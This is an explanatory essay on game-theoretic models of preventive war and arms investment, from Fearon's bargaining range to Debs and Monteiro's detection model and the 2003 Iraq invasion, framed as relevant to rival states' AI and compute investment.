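# Power shifts that states choose: what models of nuclear proliferation and preventive war predict about AI investment

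## How a shift in power can cause war

Preventive war is force that a state uses now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. It ranges from a single air raid on a weapons plant to an invasion. The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Since the 1990s political scientists have tried to work out when the motive for preventive war is strong enough to cause fighting. Their main tool is game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, and they did much of the later work with nuclear weapons programs in mind.

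How will a state respond when its rival spends heavily and visibly on a technology that may make the rival much stronger? It could accept its decline, bargain, build the same technology, or attack while it is still stronger. The same question now also arises about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time) and compute (the chips, data centers and electricity that developers need to train and run AI systems). Any answer needs a theory of why a change in power should lead to fighting at all, which is less obvious than it seems.

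### Why war is a puzzle

War destroys things that both sides want. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) starts from this waste and illustrates it with two parties who can share $100 if they agree on a split. Either can choose to fight instead, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole $100. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each (half of $100, minus $20), and neither will accept a split that gives them less. But any split that gives each more than $30 leaves both better off than fighting, because together they keep the $40 that a fight would have cost them.

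In general, let p be state A's chance of winning a war with state B, and let c_A and c_B be what the war costs each of them, as shares of the thing in dispute. War is worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B, so both prefer peace whenever A's peaceful share lies between p − c_A and p + c_B. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range, and its width is the total cost of the war. Changing p moves the range without closing it. A state with a 90 percent chance of victory can demand a great deal, but there is still a division that both sides prefer to fighting. A large difference in strength therefore does not explain why two states fight.

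The result assumes that there is some true probability of victory, that leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake, and that the states can divide what they are arguing about. Fearon allowed that the last assumption might fail in principle, but doubted that it often does. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) argues that even two states that want an object they cannot divide could hold a lottery for it, with the same odds that a war would give them, and avoid the losses of war. If they refuse, the reason must be that the loser would not hand the object over.

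That leaves two ways for rational states to end up at war. One is private information. Suppose each party in the $100 example is certain of winning. Each then values fighting at $80, and no split of $100 gives both $80. Talking may not resolve the disagreement, since a state that wants a better deal has reason to exaggerate its strength, and its rival knows this. A state may also have to hide its strength. Before the war of 1904, on Fearon's account, most Russian observers underrated Japan's army, but Japan would have made its victory less likely if it had corrected them by explaining how it planned to win.

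The other explanation, the commitment problem, needs no secrets at all.

### Promises that a stronger state would not keep

Two states have a commitment problem when they can see a deal that both prefer to war, but at least one of them would later gain by breaking it, and no court or police force can enforce it. When power is shifting, the deal depends on the rising state's promise not to use its future strength to demand more.

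A small model shows how this leads to war. The rising state is called the target, T, because an attack would hit it, and its declining rival is called the deterrer, D. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) uses the same letters. T and D divide a good worth 1 in each of two periods. T is weak in the first period and has a new capability in the second. The values below are illustrative and do not describe any actual pair of states.

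| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline value |
|---|---|---|
| w_T(0) | T's war payoff before the new capability: what it expects from fighting, net of its costs | 0.2 |
| w_D(0) | D's war payoff before the new capability | 0.6 |
| C | Cost of war: 1 − w_T(0) − w_D(0), the value that fighting destroys | 0.2 |
| w_T(1) | T's war payoff with the new capability | 0.6 |
| Δ | Size of the shift: w_T(1) − w_T(0) | 0.4 |
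| δ | Discount factor: the weight of the next period relative to the present one | 0.9 |

Suppose that in peacetime D makes the offers, gives T exactly what T could get by fighting, and keeps the rest. Suppose also that a war in the first period costs C in that period and stops T from ever gaining the capability.

If D waits, it keeps 0.8 in the first period, since T will settle for 0.2. In the second period T can get 0.6 by fighting, so D has to offer 0.6 and keeps 0.4. Discounted to the first period, that 0.4 is worth 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, so D's total is 1.16. If D attacks at once, it gets only 0.6 in the first period, but T stays weak, so D keeps 0.8 in the second. That 0.8 is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 in the first period, which brings D's total to 1.32. D attacks because this is more than it would get by waiting.

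The comparison reduces to one line. D fights now if

δΔ > C.

The left side is what D loses later by letting T grow, here 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. The right side is what D gives up now by attacking, 0.2. With these values of C and δ, D attacks if T's war payoff would rise from 0.2 to anything above about 0.42. A more destructive war makes D less willing to attack. If D expected only 0.4 from fighting, C would be 0.4, which is more than 0.36, so D would not attack.

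Both states know every number in the table, and there is a deal that both would prefer to an attack. T could take 0.25 in both periods and leave D with 0.75. D's total would be 1.425, compared with 1.32 if it attacks, and T's would be 0.475, compared with 0.38. But T will be able to get 0.6 in the second period, and D knows in advance that T will demand it.

T does have one way out in this two-period version. It could give D everything in the first period, before it becomes strong. D would then get 1 now and 0.36 from the second period, or 1.36 in all, just enough to beat an attack. This escape depends on the future being short. Powell considered states that divide a new good in every period without end, where a single payment today has to make up for a permanent loss. In the terms of the table, his condition for war is

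δw_T(1) − w_T(0) > C.

The left side of Powell's condition is now 0.54 − 0.2 = 0.34, still well above 0.2. On these baseline numbers it is only 0.02 lower than δΔ, the left side in the two-period model, and the gap vanishes as δ approaches 1. D's total payoff is also higher from war. With a discount factor of 0.9, fighting gives D 0.6 in every period, which is worth 6 in total. The best peace that T can credibly offer is the whole good today and 0.4 in each later period, which is worth 4.6. The condition for war is harder to meet here than in the two-period model because fighting destroys a fifth of the good in every period, not only in the first. Powell credits the preventive-war result to Fearon's article and his own 1999 book.

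The shift must be rapid as well as large, because the condition compares the cost of war with how far power moves from one period to the next. The same rise spread over many periods may never meet it. Powell also found the same mechanism behind two other kinds of war. One is preemptive war, in which a state attacks because striking first improves its odds. If it holds back, it gives its opponent that advantage, which is itself a sudden shift in power. The other is war over strategic territory such as the Golan Heights, where a concession today weakens a state's position in the next negotiation.

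### What the declining state is afraid of

T never attacks in this model. The two states are at peace in the second period, but D now keeps 0.4 instead of 0.8. Fearon argued that a declining state fights because it fears the terms of that later peace, not because it expects its rival to invade one day, as the usual account of preventive war holds. War will still be costly after the shift, so the risen state will usually prefer to get its gains by negotiating.

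His example is Iraq's seizure of Kuwait in 1990. He wrote that even if Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not then have invaded the United States. But control of that much oil would have given Iraq great leverage over the United States, which depended on oil, and on his reading the war for Kuwait was meant to prevent this. A rising state therefore cannot remove the danger by showing that it has no plans to attack, because D's calculation does not assume such plans.

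D has a commitment problem too. If it could commit to fighting in the second period rather than giving in to T's larger demands, T would gain nothing from its new strength and D would have no reason to attack early. But once the second period arrives, D would rather take 0.4 than fight a stronger T, and T knows this.

### How well the argument fits actual wars

Fearon's main historical case is Germany in 1914. German leaders were watching Russian military power grow, which was alarming even if they did not expect an invasion, because a stronger Russia could push harder in the Balkans and endanger Germany's ally, Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise once Russia was strong. When the crisis began, German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. Fearon did not claim that fear of Russia's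 growth caused the war by itself, as the bare model would suggest. He concluded, more believably, that it made Berlin much more willing to risk a war, probably in combination with private information.

Powell uses Britain before the Second World War to show that ignorance of the other side's aims does not fully explain war. As Britain learned more about Hitler, especially when Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939, it became surer that it would rather fight than meet his demands. If ignorance had been the whole problem, learning more should have helped Britain find terms that would satisfy him. The case is good evidence that wars can start when little uncertainty remains. It is less direct evidence for the strike condition, because Britain did not fight to prevent a sudden jump in German power of the kind the model describes.

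The 1930s also show that the condition leaves out uncertainty about the rising state's aims. In the table, D knows that T wants the same good and will take as much of it as it can. *Uncertainty, Shifting Power, and Appeasement* (Powell 1996) models a declining state that is unsure of this. If the rising state's aims are limited, the declining state does better to satisfy them. If they are unlimited, it does better to fight early, because it weakens while it waits to find out. In a later model, *Hedging for Better Bets*, the declining state can respond with limited containment, short of war. This gives the rising state less reason to fake friendliness, so cooperative behavior becomes better evidence of harmless aims. However large the shift in power, preventive war occurs in that model only when the declining state knows that the two sides' goals are incompatible. The strike condition is therefore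 best read as applying to states that already know their goals conflict.

These claims are hard to test on many wars at once, because D acts on its forecast of T's strength, while data sets record the strength that states actually had. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, a statistical study, identifies this as the main obstacle and models leaders' expectations to get around it. Erik Gartzke raised a deeper doubt in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), arguing that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that any account with sufficient conditions makes the outbreak of war partly random. Explaining one particular war is then like explaining why a coin landed on heads. If he is right, researchers can use the inequality to identify dangerous situations, but not to predict the year in which one of them turns into a war.

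### A shift that nobody chooses

Fearon's and Powell's models also treat the shift in power as given, a limitation that matters most for a technology that states have to build. In Fearon's model of preventive war, the rising state's chance of victory simply increases between the first period and the second. Powell makes the same assumption and suggests differences in economic growth or political development as possible causes. In both models, the rising state cannot choose to stay weak, and the declining state can only fight or accept the rise.

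This is an exogenous power shift, meaning a change in relative power that no state in the model chooses. An endogenous power shift results from a state's own decision to invest. (Powell also uses "endogenous" for shifts that follow from giving up territory, which is a different case.) Faster population growth is close to exogenous. The shift from a uranium enrichment plant is endogenous, as is the shift from a cluster of data centers if it yields new military power, because someone has to decide to build it, pay for it, and wait for it to work. According to Debs and Monteiro, most large and rapid shifts come from military investments like these.

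When T chooses whether to shift the balance of power, the strike condition describes only D's decision. T can use the same condition to work out whether D would attack before it spends anything, and can decide not to build. Fearon made a related point when he noted that a rising state may want to give away or limit the sources of its new strength, because doing so may prevent an attack. But he was thinking of a state that was already rising, and of the old European practice of letting rivals take compensating territory.

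## 1993 to 2012: models in which states choose how much to arm

*Guns, Butter, and Anarchy* (Powell 1993), published two years before Fearon's article, lets states choose how much to arm. In its model, two states divide their resources in every period between military power and the things they value for their own sake, and decide whether to attack each other. A state becomes stronger only by spending on arms, rather than on a fixed schedule, and that spending leaves it less to consume.

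### Arming just enough to deter

Powell found conditions under which neither state ever attacks. Both states prefer one of these peaceful outcomes to all the others. In it, each state buys just enough arms to make an attack unattractive to its rival, because any further spending would only reduce its own consumption.

Suppose, using illustrative numbers rather than Powell's, that each state has an income of 10 a year, spends 2 on arms and consumes 8. The winner of a war would get 15 a year, which is both incomes less the damage, and could consume all of it because it would have no rival left to arm against. The loser would get nothing. An attack is then worth 15 times the chance of victory, which is more than the 8 from peace only if that chance is above 53 percent. Each state has "enough" arms if they keep its rival's chance of victory below that figure.

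The burden grows when conquest becomes more rewarding. If war did less damage and the winner got 16 a year, each state would have to hold its rival's chance of winning below 50 percent. A technology that favors the attacker also raises the burden, because the same arms then protect the defender less. Deterrence fails if it costs too much. If each state had to spend 3 on arms, peace would be worth only 7 to it. An even chance of 15 is worth 7.5, so both would rather fight than keep arming. But *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager 2024) finds that where war does occur, a greater advantage for attackers leaves states better off, because their wars tend to be shorter and less costly.

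In Powell's model, states take turns, and the peaceful result depends on this. While one state chooses its arms and decides whether to attack, the other cannot adjust. If a state spends less on arms, its rival can therefore exploit the gap before the state can close it. The model explains a long armed peace well, but its peaceful equilibrium cannot explain why some armed rivals fight.

Some recent evidence suggests that arming deters. Benmelech and Monteiro (2025), in *Military Spending and War*, compared defense budgets and armed conflicts across countries over 75 years. (This is Joao Monteiro, not the Nuno Monteiro who wrote with Debs.) Higher spending had no effect on the risk of conflict in the short run and led to a small, lasting decline in the long run. This is evidence against the fear that every buildup provokes a war. It is weaker evidence about an unusual program that could change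 the balance of power all at once, because an average over ordinary budgets may not show the effects of such programs.

### When no level of arms is stable

Jackson and Morelli (2009), in *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars*, changed the timing and no longer found a lasting peace. In their model, countries choose arms simultaneously, see each other's choices, and then decide whether to fight. In the basic version, they cannot bargain. If they stay at peace, their arms return to zero and they choose again in the next period.

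The outcome depends on the cost of war. Jackson and Morelli gave an example in their 2007 draft, restated here in round numbers. Each country has 100 to spend in each period and values the next period half as much as the present one. Its chance of victory equals its share of the two countries' total arms. The winner keeps its own resources and gains half of the loser's, while the loser keeps nothing.

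If war costs each side more than 50, neither country arms, because the future gains from conquering an unarmed neighbor are worth only 50 today. If it costs less than 12.5, each spends 37.5 on arms and they fight at once, because each prefers an even chance of getting 150 in every later period, with no more arms to buy, to spending 37.5 on arms every period and keeping 62.5.

Between 12.5 and 50, no fixed level of arms is stable. If both countries had large forces and were sure of peace, each could save money by buying slightly less, because its rival would still be deterred from attacking. But if both buy very little, either can gain by arming heavily and attacking. In the only solution, each country chooses its level of arms at random, with a specific probability for each level.

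Jackson and Morelli showed that when the countries behave symmetrically, this mixture must include three kinds of arms level. A country at a "dove" level never attacks, but its rival sometimes attacks it. A country at a "hawk" level sometimes attacks and is never attacked. A "deterrent" level is a poor choice against weaker opponents but deters some hawks from attacking. War breaks out when a hawk faces a dove, which may not happen for a long time.

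The deterrent level is necessary because hawks and doves alone could not coexist. If arming like a hawk were worthwhile against a dove, it would be even more worthwhile against another hawk, because two hawks leave each other alone while a dove facing a hawk has to fight a damaging war. No state would then choose to be a dove.

Governments do not choose defense budgets at random, but Jackson and Morelli suggest that their choices may look random to a rival who cannot see the considerations behind them. Alternatively, the probabilities could describe how arms levels vary across many countries, each of which makes a definite choice.

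Better weapons can make war less likely in this model. In a simplified version with three arms levels, Jackson and Morelli raised the hawk's chance of beating a dove. This makes being a dove worse, so countries will choose it only if they expect to meet fewer hawks. It also makes being a hawk better, so every country would choose that unless doves became rarer too. In equilibrium, there are therefore fewer hawks and doves, and more countries choose the deterrent level. Countries may not be better off overall, since the extra peace can come with higher spending.

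The historical support for the model is thin. Jackson and Morelli predict that if binding settlements become easier to reach, there will be more disputes and wider differences in arms, but fewer wars. They found all three trends in data for 1816 to 2000, although the fall in wars per country was significant only at the 10 percent level. They acknowledge that explicit negotiated settlements became rarer over the same period, which fits poorly with an explanation that relies on settlements.

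Resetting arms to zero also leaves out buildups, in which each year's weapons add to the last year's. Jackson and Morelli expected some risk of war to remain if they included buildups, but found even simple cases hard to solve. In a later draft on arms races, Fearon found that armed conflict becomes possible when either state departs from the expected course of the race, and that early departures are more dangerous than late ones.

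### Trading power itself

In the standard commitment problem, a rising state's future strength can provoke a war. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asked why the rising state does not give some of that strength away to avoid the war. He proved that if both states have complete information and can negotiate over the sources of their power, a shift in power between them never leads to war, however large or fast it is.

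He began with a two-period model in which war does occur. In the letters of the previous section, let p(1) and p(2) be T's chance of victory in each period, and c_D the one-time cost of war to D. T makes the offers. D attacks if

p(2) > [(1 + δ)/δ] p(1) + [(1 − δ)/δ] c_D.

With a discount factor of 0.9, T's chance of victory has to more than double from one period to the next. If it starts at 0.2 and war costs D 0.2, a rise to 0.45 is enough.

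Chadefaux then let an offer cover military resources as well as the disputed good. Holding more of these resources makes a state more likely to win a war, but they have no other value. The proof works by finding an offer that both states prefer to fighting. T offers to freeze the military balance where it is and takes 0.2 of the good, which matches its present chance of winning a war. D gets the other 0.8. In the next period T offers the least D would accept, which is what D would expect from fighting then, 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. D's total is 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1.34. An immediate war would give it 1.32, so it accepts. T gets 0.56 from the deal and only 0.18 from war, if war costs it 0.2 as well.

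D does not have to trust T's intentions in this bargain. T will still demand as much as it can in the second period, but it will not have gained the strength to demand more.

A demilitarized zone uses the same idea. When two armies withdraw from a border, neither can easily launch a surprise attack, so each loses less by waiting. Chadefaux cites the withdrawal of Indian and Pakistani troops from their common border in 2002. In another of his examples, the French prime minister, René Viviani, ordered French troops on 30 July 1914 to pull back ten kilometers from the German border. But General Joffre later reversed the order, and France and Germany were at war within days.

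The proof assumes that once the states agree on a division of military resources, that division stays in place until they next bargain. This is more realistic for fleets, which take years to build, than for troops, who can march back to a border in a few days. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the navies of five powers, required the destruction of 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. A state that wanted to cheat could not have replaced them quickly.

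Other kinds of power are hard to trade in the right amount. A state cannot give up half of its first nuclear weapon. If it gives up the whole weapon, it may become too weak to trust its rival, but if it keeps the weapon, the rival may still want to attack. Knowledge and experience are also hard to hand over. Chadefaux answers that they win wars mainly in combination with material things, which states can limit. This is a good answer for navies, but a weaker one for a weapon that a state's scientists could quickly rebuild.

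Economic growth raises another problem, because the same money can buy consumption or weapons. Chadefaux notes that China may not want to slow its economy just to reassure its neighbors. In 1996 Fearon had modeled states that bargain over a source of power, such as territory, and found that they still avoid war. Chadefaux showed that this result requires both states to value the future equally. If the rising state is much more impatient, it may refuse to make the large concession today that a patient declining state would need.

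A bargain between two states can also fail because of other states or opponents at home. The weapons that T gives up to satisfy D may have protected T from a third state. Leaders can also face danger at home. In 1930 an assassin tried to kill the Japanese prime minister Hamaguchi, who had signed a naval agreement that many on the right saw as treason.

Chadefaux suspects that bargains over power are more common than the record shows, because states often restrain themselves without any talks. The eighteenth-century French minister Choiseul, for example, kept the French navy at two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid alarming it. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test, since almost any peaceful shift could count as a silent bargain. The theorem is more useful for explaining wars. If two well-informed states fight over a shift in power, something must have made trading that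 power impossible or not worthwhile.

### A new weapon that spreads

Poor monitoring is one such obstacle. In *Arms Diffusion and War*, Bas and Coe (2012) consider a new military technology that may spread from one state to another when the states cannot watch each other well enough to enforce arms control. As in the older approach, chance determines when a state gets the weapon. Bas and Coe defend this assumption by arguing that some weapons are so valuable for their price that any state able to get them will try. Their model adds uncertainty about when the power shift will come.

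Suppose that D has the weapon and T does not. In each period of peace, T acquires it with probability λ. Let p_10 be D's chance of winning a war while it alone has the weapon, and p_11 its chance once both have it. War costs them c_D and c_T in every period. D attacks if

p_10 − c_D + [δ/(1 − δ)] λ(p_10 − p_11) > 1 + [δ/(1 − δ)] λ(c_D + c_T).

This can hold only if D's loss of advantage, p_10 − p_11, is larger than the combined costs of war. The loss must also be likely enough. If p_10 is 0.9, p_11 is 0.5, each side's cost is 0.1 and δ is 0.9, D attacks only when λ is above about 11 percent. If T seems to need many more years, D prefers not to attack.

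The chance of success usually rises as a weapons program advances. D may therefore put off war and its losses until T is close to finishing, though T may finish early. This gives T a reason to hide its progress. Bas and Coe think this helps explain why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union before the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949. American intelligence had thought the test would most likely come by 1953, with a low probability of one in 1951 or 1952. Other scholars explain American restraint by the military toll of such a war or moral objections to it.

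Bas and Coe concede that their model cannot settle the dispute. Their best evidence is that the United States greatly strengthened its forces within two years of deciding to, so it may have been weak earlier partly because it chose to wait.

In their model, war can also start before either side has the weapon, if one state is much more likely to get it first or if the states expect that whoever gets it first will attack to protect its monopoly. Power can shift first toward one side and then toward the other, so the declining state may also have good reason to fear a later war, in addition to the terms of a later peace that it feared in Fearon's model. Bas and Coe apply this to the 1967 war, when Israel was much closer to a nuclear weapon than Egypt, though historians disagree about how much Israel's program contributed to that war.

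Bas and Coe's example of war after one side has a new weapon comes from New Zealand in the early nineteenth century, when Maori tribes that had bought muskets from European traders attacked tribes that had none. They argue that the attackers wanted to act before the traders reached their rivals. That may be right, but muskets also made conquest easier, which could have been reason enough to attack. The model predicts that such wars will be rare when nobody can tell what the next technology will do, because most new weapons change the balance of power only slightly.

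Debs and Monteiro objected that earlier models of arming let new arms take effect at once, so a rival never gets the chance to attack a state that has paid for a weapon but does not have it yet. In Jackson and Morelli's model, for example, countries can fight with new weapons in the same period they buy them. In Debs and Monteiro's model, the weapon arrives one period after the investment, and the rival may or may not see the investment in time to strike.

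## 2014: why hidden investment leads to war and visible investment need not

Debs and Monteiro modeled the shift in power as a choice because they held that military investment, not economic growth, causes most large and rapid shifts. Monteiro and Debs later wrote in *An Economic Theory of War* (2018) that large and rapid economic shifts are exceedingly rare. That is a problem for explanations of war based on economic growth, because the strike condition requires a large shift in power from one period to the next.

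However, past shifts are an incomplete guide to the danger. They leave out shifts that a state never attempted because it expected an attack, and if Debs and Monteiro are right, those are some of the most important cases. Only a model of the decision to invest can account for them.

### One period between paying and gaining

The two-period version of their model keeps the target and the deterrer from the earlier example and gives T a decision to make:

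1. T decides whether to invest, at a cost of k. The new capability will be ready only in the second period.
2. D looks for signs of an investment. If T has invested, D sees it with probability p_s, the detection probability. If T has not invested, D sees nothing.
3. D either attacks or offers T a share of the good.
4. If D attacks, T stays weak in the second period. If D does not attack and T has invested, T's war payoff rises from w_T(0) to w_T(1), and D has to offer it more.

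D never gets a false alarm in this game. When it sees nothing, either T has not invested or D has missed the investment.

In their online appendix, Debs and Monteiro set out three comparisons that determine what happens. T gains from an investment that D does not stop if

δΔ > k.

D would rather attack than accept an investment it knows about if

δΔ > C,

which is the strike condition again. The threat of an attack is enough to stop T from investing if

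(1 − p_s)δΔ ≤ k.

The left side of this detection condition is T's expected gain if D attacks every investment it sees and otherwise leaves T alone.

If the new capability is not worth the investment, T does not build it and there is peace. If it is worth the investment but D would lose more from war than from the shift, T builds the weapon and D accepts it, so there is still peace. This would happen in the baseline example if C were 0.4 instead of 0.2. D's ability to see the program matters only in the remaining case, where T wants to build and D would fight to stop it.

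If D sees everything, p_s is 1, the left side of the detection condition is zero, and T never invests. With the baseline values and an investment cost of 0.05, investing would provoke an attack and leave T with 0.33 instead of 0.38. D's threat to attack is credible because attacking gives it 1.32, while letting T build gives it 1.16. D has no reason to attack a T that has not invested, because peace with a weak T gives it 1.52.

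This result holds however large the shift is. A larger Δ makes T want the capability more, but it also makes D more willing to fight, so T can be even more certain that it would never get to use the capability. With an exogenous shift, the same baseline numbers led to war because T could not choose to stay weak.

The result depends on T knowing that D would attack. If T overestimates how much war would hurt D, it may invest openly, and D will attack. Even when two governments can both see a program, they may disagree about how either would respond to it.

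### How good detection has to be

Suppose again that T's investment costs 0.05 and would gain it 0.36 if it succeeded. T then needs a 14 percent chance of success to break even (0.05 ÷ 0.36). If D attacks only when it sees an investment, T's chance of success is 1 − p_s. Peace therefore requires a p_s of at least 0.86.

Now suppose D detects only half of all investments. In equilibrium both states must act unpredictably, as the countries in Jackson and Morelli's model did when choosing their arms. If D never attacked without evidence, an investment would have an even chance of success and be worth 0.18 to T, so T would always invest. D would then want to attack even when it saw nothing. But if D always attacked, T would keep its 0.05 rather than invest, and D would have no reason to attack. Each state therefore chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between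 its options.

T is undecided about investing if its chance of success is exactly 14 percent. D misses half of all investments, so to keep T's chance at 14 percent, it must leave T alone 28 percent of the time when it sees nothing and attack the other 72 percent.

When D sees nothing, it is indifferent between waiting and war if the expected loss from waiting equals the loss from war. D would lose 0.36 from a hidden investment and 0.2 from a war, so it is indifferent when it thinks there is a 56 percent chance (0.2 ÷ 0.36) that T has invested. This requires T to invest with probability 0.71. Out of 100 such situations, T would invest in about 71, and D would detect half of those investments, about 36. D would see nothing in the remaining 64, and T would have a hidden program in about 36 of them, or 56 percent.

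Out of 100 situations, D attacks in all 36 where it detects an investment and in 46 (72 percent) of the 64 where it detects none, so war breaks out 82 times. In about 21 of those wars, or about a quarter, T had not invested. Debs and Monteiro call these wars mistaken, but D starts them deliberately, knowing that it may be wrong.

The same steps give the results for other levels of detection.

| Detection probability, p_s | T invests | D attacks if it sees nothing | War | Share of wars that are mistaken |
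|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 44% |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 25% |
| 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.31 | 0.78 | 5% |
| Just below 0.86 | 0.90 | almost 0 | 0.78 | almost 0 |
| Above the threshold | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |

Raising the probability of detection from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the probability of war only from 0.82 to 0.78. When detection is better, finding nothing is stronger evidence that T has not invested, so D attacks less often on suspicion alone. T responds by investing more often, and D detects most of those investments. Out of 100 situations, wars on suspicion fall from 46 to 9, but wars after a detected investment rise from 36 to 69. Mistaken wars, in which T had not invested, fall from a quarter of all wars to a twentieth.

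Neither state gains on average from this improvement. Anywhere below the detection threshold, D's expected payoff is 1.32, the same as if it attacked at once, and T's is 0.38. Above the threshold, D's is 1.52. D should therefore pay nothing for inspections that raise p_s from 0.5 to 0.8, but up to 0.2, the full cost of a war, for inspections that raise it to 0.87. Monitoring of enrichment plants or data centers could improve a great deal and leave the danger of war almost unchanged.

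The threshold depends on the size of the shift and the cost of the investment. If Δ were 0.6 instead of 0.4, peace would require a p_s of 0.91, because T would risk investing with a smaller chance of success. If the investment cost 0.15 instead of 0.05, a p_s of 0.58 would be enough, and the probability of war at a p_s of 0.5 would be 0.46 instead of 0.82. These probabilities are not forecasts, but the sudden drop at the threshold remains when the numbers change.

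Real governments would probably see a less sudden drop. Both states in the model know p_s exactly, while actual intelligence agencies do not know what share of secret programs they miss. A target may believe that it can hide when it cannot, or a deterrer may doubt agencies that are in fact good enough. The threshold is also high partly because D bargains so hard. It gives T no more in peace than T would get by fighting, so a T that D catches loses nothing except its investment. (D can also pay T not to build, though Debs and Monteiro find that such deals may fail even between very patient states.)

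### Why more effective strikes hit more innocent states

In the two-period game, T cannot try again after an attack because there is no third period. In their repeated game, which has no last period, Debs and Monteiro let an attack stop T from investing for N periods, and they call N the effectiveness of a preventive war. N might be low for an air raid on one plant and high for an invasion that replaces the government. Once T completes its capability, T keeps it forever.

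War costs D only in the period when it attacks, unlike in Powell's model, where fighting destroyed part of the good in every period. D can therefore spread the cost of a war over the time that the war buys. If T is going to build at its next opportunity anyway, D attacks a program that it sees only if

δΔ > [(1 − δ)/(1 − δ^(N+1))] C.

The right side shrinks as N grows, so a more effective strike can turn a peaceful buildup into a war. For a small shift, with Δ at 0.1 and the other values at their baseline, the left side is 0.09. If an attack delays T by one period, the right side is 0.105, and D lets T build. If it delays T by two periods, the right side is 0.074, and D attacks.

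A more effective strike also makes D more willing to attack when it has seen nothing. With the baseline shift of 0.4 and D detecting half of all investments, D is willing to strike at a 4 percent chance that T has invested if an attack lasts one period (N = 1), and at a 0.9 percent chance if it lasts ten (N = 10). T knows how little suspicion D needs, so it invests in only about 8 percent of the periods when it could if N is 1, and in under 2 percent if N is 10. D still attacks, and it is nearly always mistaken. Wars in which T had not invested make up 92 percent of all wars when N is 1 and 98 percent when N is 10.

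The figures are this extreme because D compares a single loss of 0.2 with the risk of losing 0.4 in every later period, but their direction is general. Debs and Monteiro conclude that more effective preventive wars are more likely to hit states that are not arming. In this example, the probability of war stays near 97 percent in any period when T can invest, and a longer-lasting strike leaves fewer such periods, so war does not become more frequent.

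Peace through detection is also harder to achieve when the game has no end. T pays its 0.05 once and enjoys the gain in every later period, so the detection condition becomes

(1 − p_s)δΔ ≤ (1 − δ)k.

With the baseline numbers, the threshold rises from 0.86 to 0.986, so D would have to catch all but about one in 70 investments. D's room for error shrinks as the cost of a capability falls relative to its lasting value.

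### The invasion of Iraq in 2003

Debs and Monteiro's main case is the American-led invasion of Iraq in March 2003. Many scholars blame the war on misjudgment in Washington and Baghdad. In *What Caused the Iraq War?*, a summary of their argument for a political science blog, Debs and Monteiro (2013) replied that a model of two rational governments can explain the war.

On this reading, the United States mainly aimed to stop a suspected Iraqi nuclear program. A nuclear weapon would have protected Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, from outside attempts to remove him, so Washington expected a large and rapid shift in power (a large Δ). It expected to lose comparatively little in a war against a non-nuclear Iraq (a small C), because American forces had won so easily in the Gulf War of 1991.

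Both of those things had been true for years, so Debs and Monteiro attribute the timing to the attacks of September 11, 2001. American leaders afterward trusted their intelligence agencies less to find threats in time, which corresponds to a lower p_s. They also began to fear, on what Debs and Monteiro describe as flimsy intelligence, that Iraq might give a nuclear weapon to terrorists, and this raised the harm they expected from an Iraqi bomb.

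Washington then demanded conclusive proof that Iraq had disarmed. In September 2002 Saddam agreed to admit United Nations inspectors for the first time in nearly four years, but their findings were ambiguous. The United States invaded, and it became clear only afterward that Iraq had no such weapons and no consistent program to build them. Debs and Monteiro consider this a mistaken preventive war.

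They connect it with the "one percent doctrine" attributed to Vice President Dick Cheney, under which the United States would treat an unlikely but disastrous threat as if it were certain. A similar rule is rational in the repeated game, where D attacked at a suspicion of just under 1 percent when a strike lasted ten periods. The two figures are close only by coincidence, because the game's values are illustrative, but the reasoning is the same. A small chance of a permanent loss can outweigh the certain losses of a war if D expects those losses to be small and the war to be effective.

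The comparison with North Korea is the best part of the case. North Korea had a nuclear weapons program, and the United States did not attack it. Debs and Monteiro point out that North Korea could do great damage to the United States and its allies with conventional weapons, so C was high. They also argue that a North Korean bomb would change little, because the United States had few military options against North Korea even without one. With a high C and a low Δ, the strike condition fails and the model predicts that D will tolerate the program. The same administration thus faced two suspected programs in the same years and attacked the state that had none. Still, Debs and Monteiro had no independent measure of Δ or C, and they chose values for both countries knowing what had happened.

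### Whether uncertainty caused the war

Debs and Monteiro were arguing against the political scientist David Lake. In *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory* (2010), Lake held that private information had not been an important obstacle to a settlement. He argued that each government had deluded itself and that scholars needed a behavioral theory of war. When Debs and Monteiro published their case on the blog Duck of Minerva, Lake answered them there.

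Lake agreed that the delay between investing and gaining power was a useful addition, but he questioned whether the administration had been uncertain. By his account, nearly everyone in it was completely convinced that Iraq was developing weapons of mass destruction. A government that certain acts as if it had full information, even if its information is wrong.

This objection concerns the model's assumption that D never has a false alarm, in which it believes it has seen a program where there is none. In the model, D attacks by mistake only when it has seen nothing and T might be hiding something. If Lake is right about what officials believed, the war was a kind of mistake that the model does not cover. If officials instead feared what they might be missing, Debs and Monteiro's account fits well. The administration's records, rather than game theory, could settle which is right.

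Lake also asked why Saddam had not cleared himself of suspicion. By Lake's account, Saddam deliberately obscured his intentions and actions through the 1990s and until the inspectors returned, because he wanted Iran and Iraq's potentially rebellious Shia majority to stay unsure about his weapons. Debs and Monteiro accept that he may have had these audiences in mind, but answer that he had been addressing them for more than a decade, so this cannot explain why war came in 2003. They add that he had a risky plan. He hoped that Russia or France would oppose an invasion, or that American casualties would turn the public against it.

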